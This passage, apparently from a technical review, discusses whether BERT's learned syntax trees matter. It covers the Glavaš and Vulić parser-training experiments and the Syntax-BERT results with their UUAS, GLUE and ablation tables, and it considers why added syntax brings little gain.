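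Because this experiment changes the training and observes the effect on the tree, it is better evidence about cause than a comparison of existing models. It suggests that BERT keeps an accurate tree only while its training rewards using word order. But the tree could be a by-product of something else that depends on word order, so the result doesn't show that BERT uses the tree to fill in missing words.

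Gauthier and Levy, who were mainly interested in the brain, used scans of eight people reading 384 sentences to test how well brain activity predicted each model's sentence vectors. Shuffling words across paragraphs improved the match, although it damaged the tree. They don't conclude that the brain lacks syntax, because the scans may be too slow to capture it or the readers may have processed the sentences only superficially.

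### Adding syntax to BERT

If BERT's trees are useful but imperfect, improving them should help with other tasks. Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, tested this by training BERT and RoBERTa as dependency parsers before fine-tuning them on natural language inference, paraphrase identification and commonsense reasoning. Both models learned to parse well, with BERT finding the correct head for 91.9% of words in English web text and RoBERTa for 93.0%.

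However, parser training had a "very limited and inconsistent effect" on the later tasks. Glavaš and Vulić also tried freezing the original parameters and training small added layers instead, to check whether parser training had overwritten useful knowledge, but this didn't change the conclusion.

Parser training helped only when multilingual models learned to parse German, French, Turkish or Chinese, were fine-tuned on a task in English, and were then tested on the same task in the language they had learned to parse. But extra gap-filling training helped about as much, so the benefit may have come from seeing more of the language rather than from learning its trees.

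*Syntax-BERT* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had more success by giving the model a parse of each sentence while processing it. A separate parser produces a dependency tree and a phrase-structure tree. These trees determine which words can attend to each other in up to 92 parallel versions of self-attention. One version might connect each word only to the words it depends on directly, and another only to words three links away that are neither above nor below it in the tree. An added layer learns how much weight to give each version for the task.

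The table shows UUAS and the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, with and without the trees.

| Model | UUAS, original | UUAS, with trees | GLUE, original | GLUE, with trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 79.8 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| BERT-large | 82.5 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.7 |

Both scores rose in all three models, but BERT-large had the smallest gain in UUAS and the largest on GLUE. The gains in UUAS are hard to interpret. The model receives a parse as input, so its vectors should reflect that parse whether or not the later layers use it. The UUAS figures for the original BERT models are the same as those Hewitt and Manning published, so differences in how the two teams trained their probes may explain some of the gain.

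An ablation gives better evidence that the trees themselves helped. Bai and colleagues replaced the connections based on trees with random ones, keeping the number of parameters the same:

| Version of BERT-large | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.9 | 60.5 | 87.6 |
| Random connections | 95.0 | 60.5 | 88.0 |
| Connections from parse trees | 96.1 | 61.9 | 89.6 |

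Most of the gain disappeared with random connections, so it depended on the parses and not just on the added components. The experiment shows that BERT can benefit from being given a parse tree, but not that it relies on the tree in its own vectors.

Others have added simpler kinds of syntactic information. Sundararaman, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Syntax-Infused Transformer and BERT models for Machine Translation and Natural Language Understanding*, reported that adding syntactic features during fine-tuning improved BERT's results on several GLUE tasks. Tziafas, Kogkalidis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision*, trained a Dutch model both to fill in missing words and to predict a detailed grammatical category for each word. It performed about as well as established models with about a tenth of the usual amount of training text. Grammatical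 labels could make up for having less text, but testing this requires a comparison with a model trained on the same text without the labels.

### Already present or not needed

Glavaš and Vulić found that parser training made almost no difference to BERT's performance on the tasks they tested, and there are two possible explanations. BERT may already have learned the syntax it needs from plain text, so parser training teaches it little new. Or the tasks may not require syntax, in which case better trees wouldn't help even if BERT's own trees were poor.

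Some evidence favours the first explanation. Glavaš and Vulić found that parser training barely changed the vectors of models that had already seen enough text in the language. When Bai and colleagues supplied trees to a transformer without pretraining, its accuracy on MNLI, the inference dataset, rose from 71.4% to 74.1%. BERT-base gained only 0.6 points, and BERT-large lost 0.1. Bai and colleagues suggest that BERT-large may already have learned enough in pretraining, but almost any extra help is likely to benefit a weak model more than a strong one.

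The second explanation also has support. Glavaš and Vulić cite several studies in which BERT often gave the same answer after researchers shuffled a sentence's words. BERT can't have been relying much on the parse for those answers.

A third possibility is that parser training improves the tree but fine-tuning then undoes the improvement. This is plausible because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found that UUAS fell in every task except parsing. Probing the models after parser training and again after fine-tuning would show whether the improvement lasts.

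Researchers could separate the first two explanations by giving the same parser training to a model with no recoverable trees, such as the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences. If the tasks need syntax, the shuffled model should improve much more than ordinary RoBERTa. The parser training would also teach it about word order, so researchers would need to train a control copy to fill gaps in the same sentences without seeing their trees.
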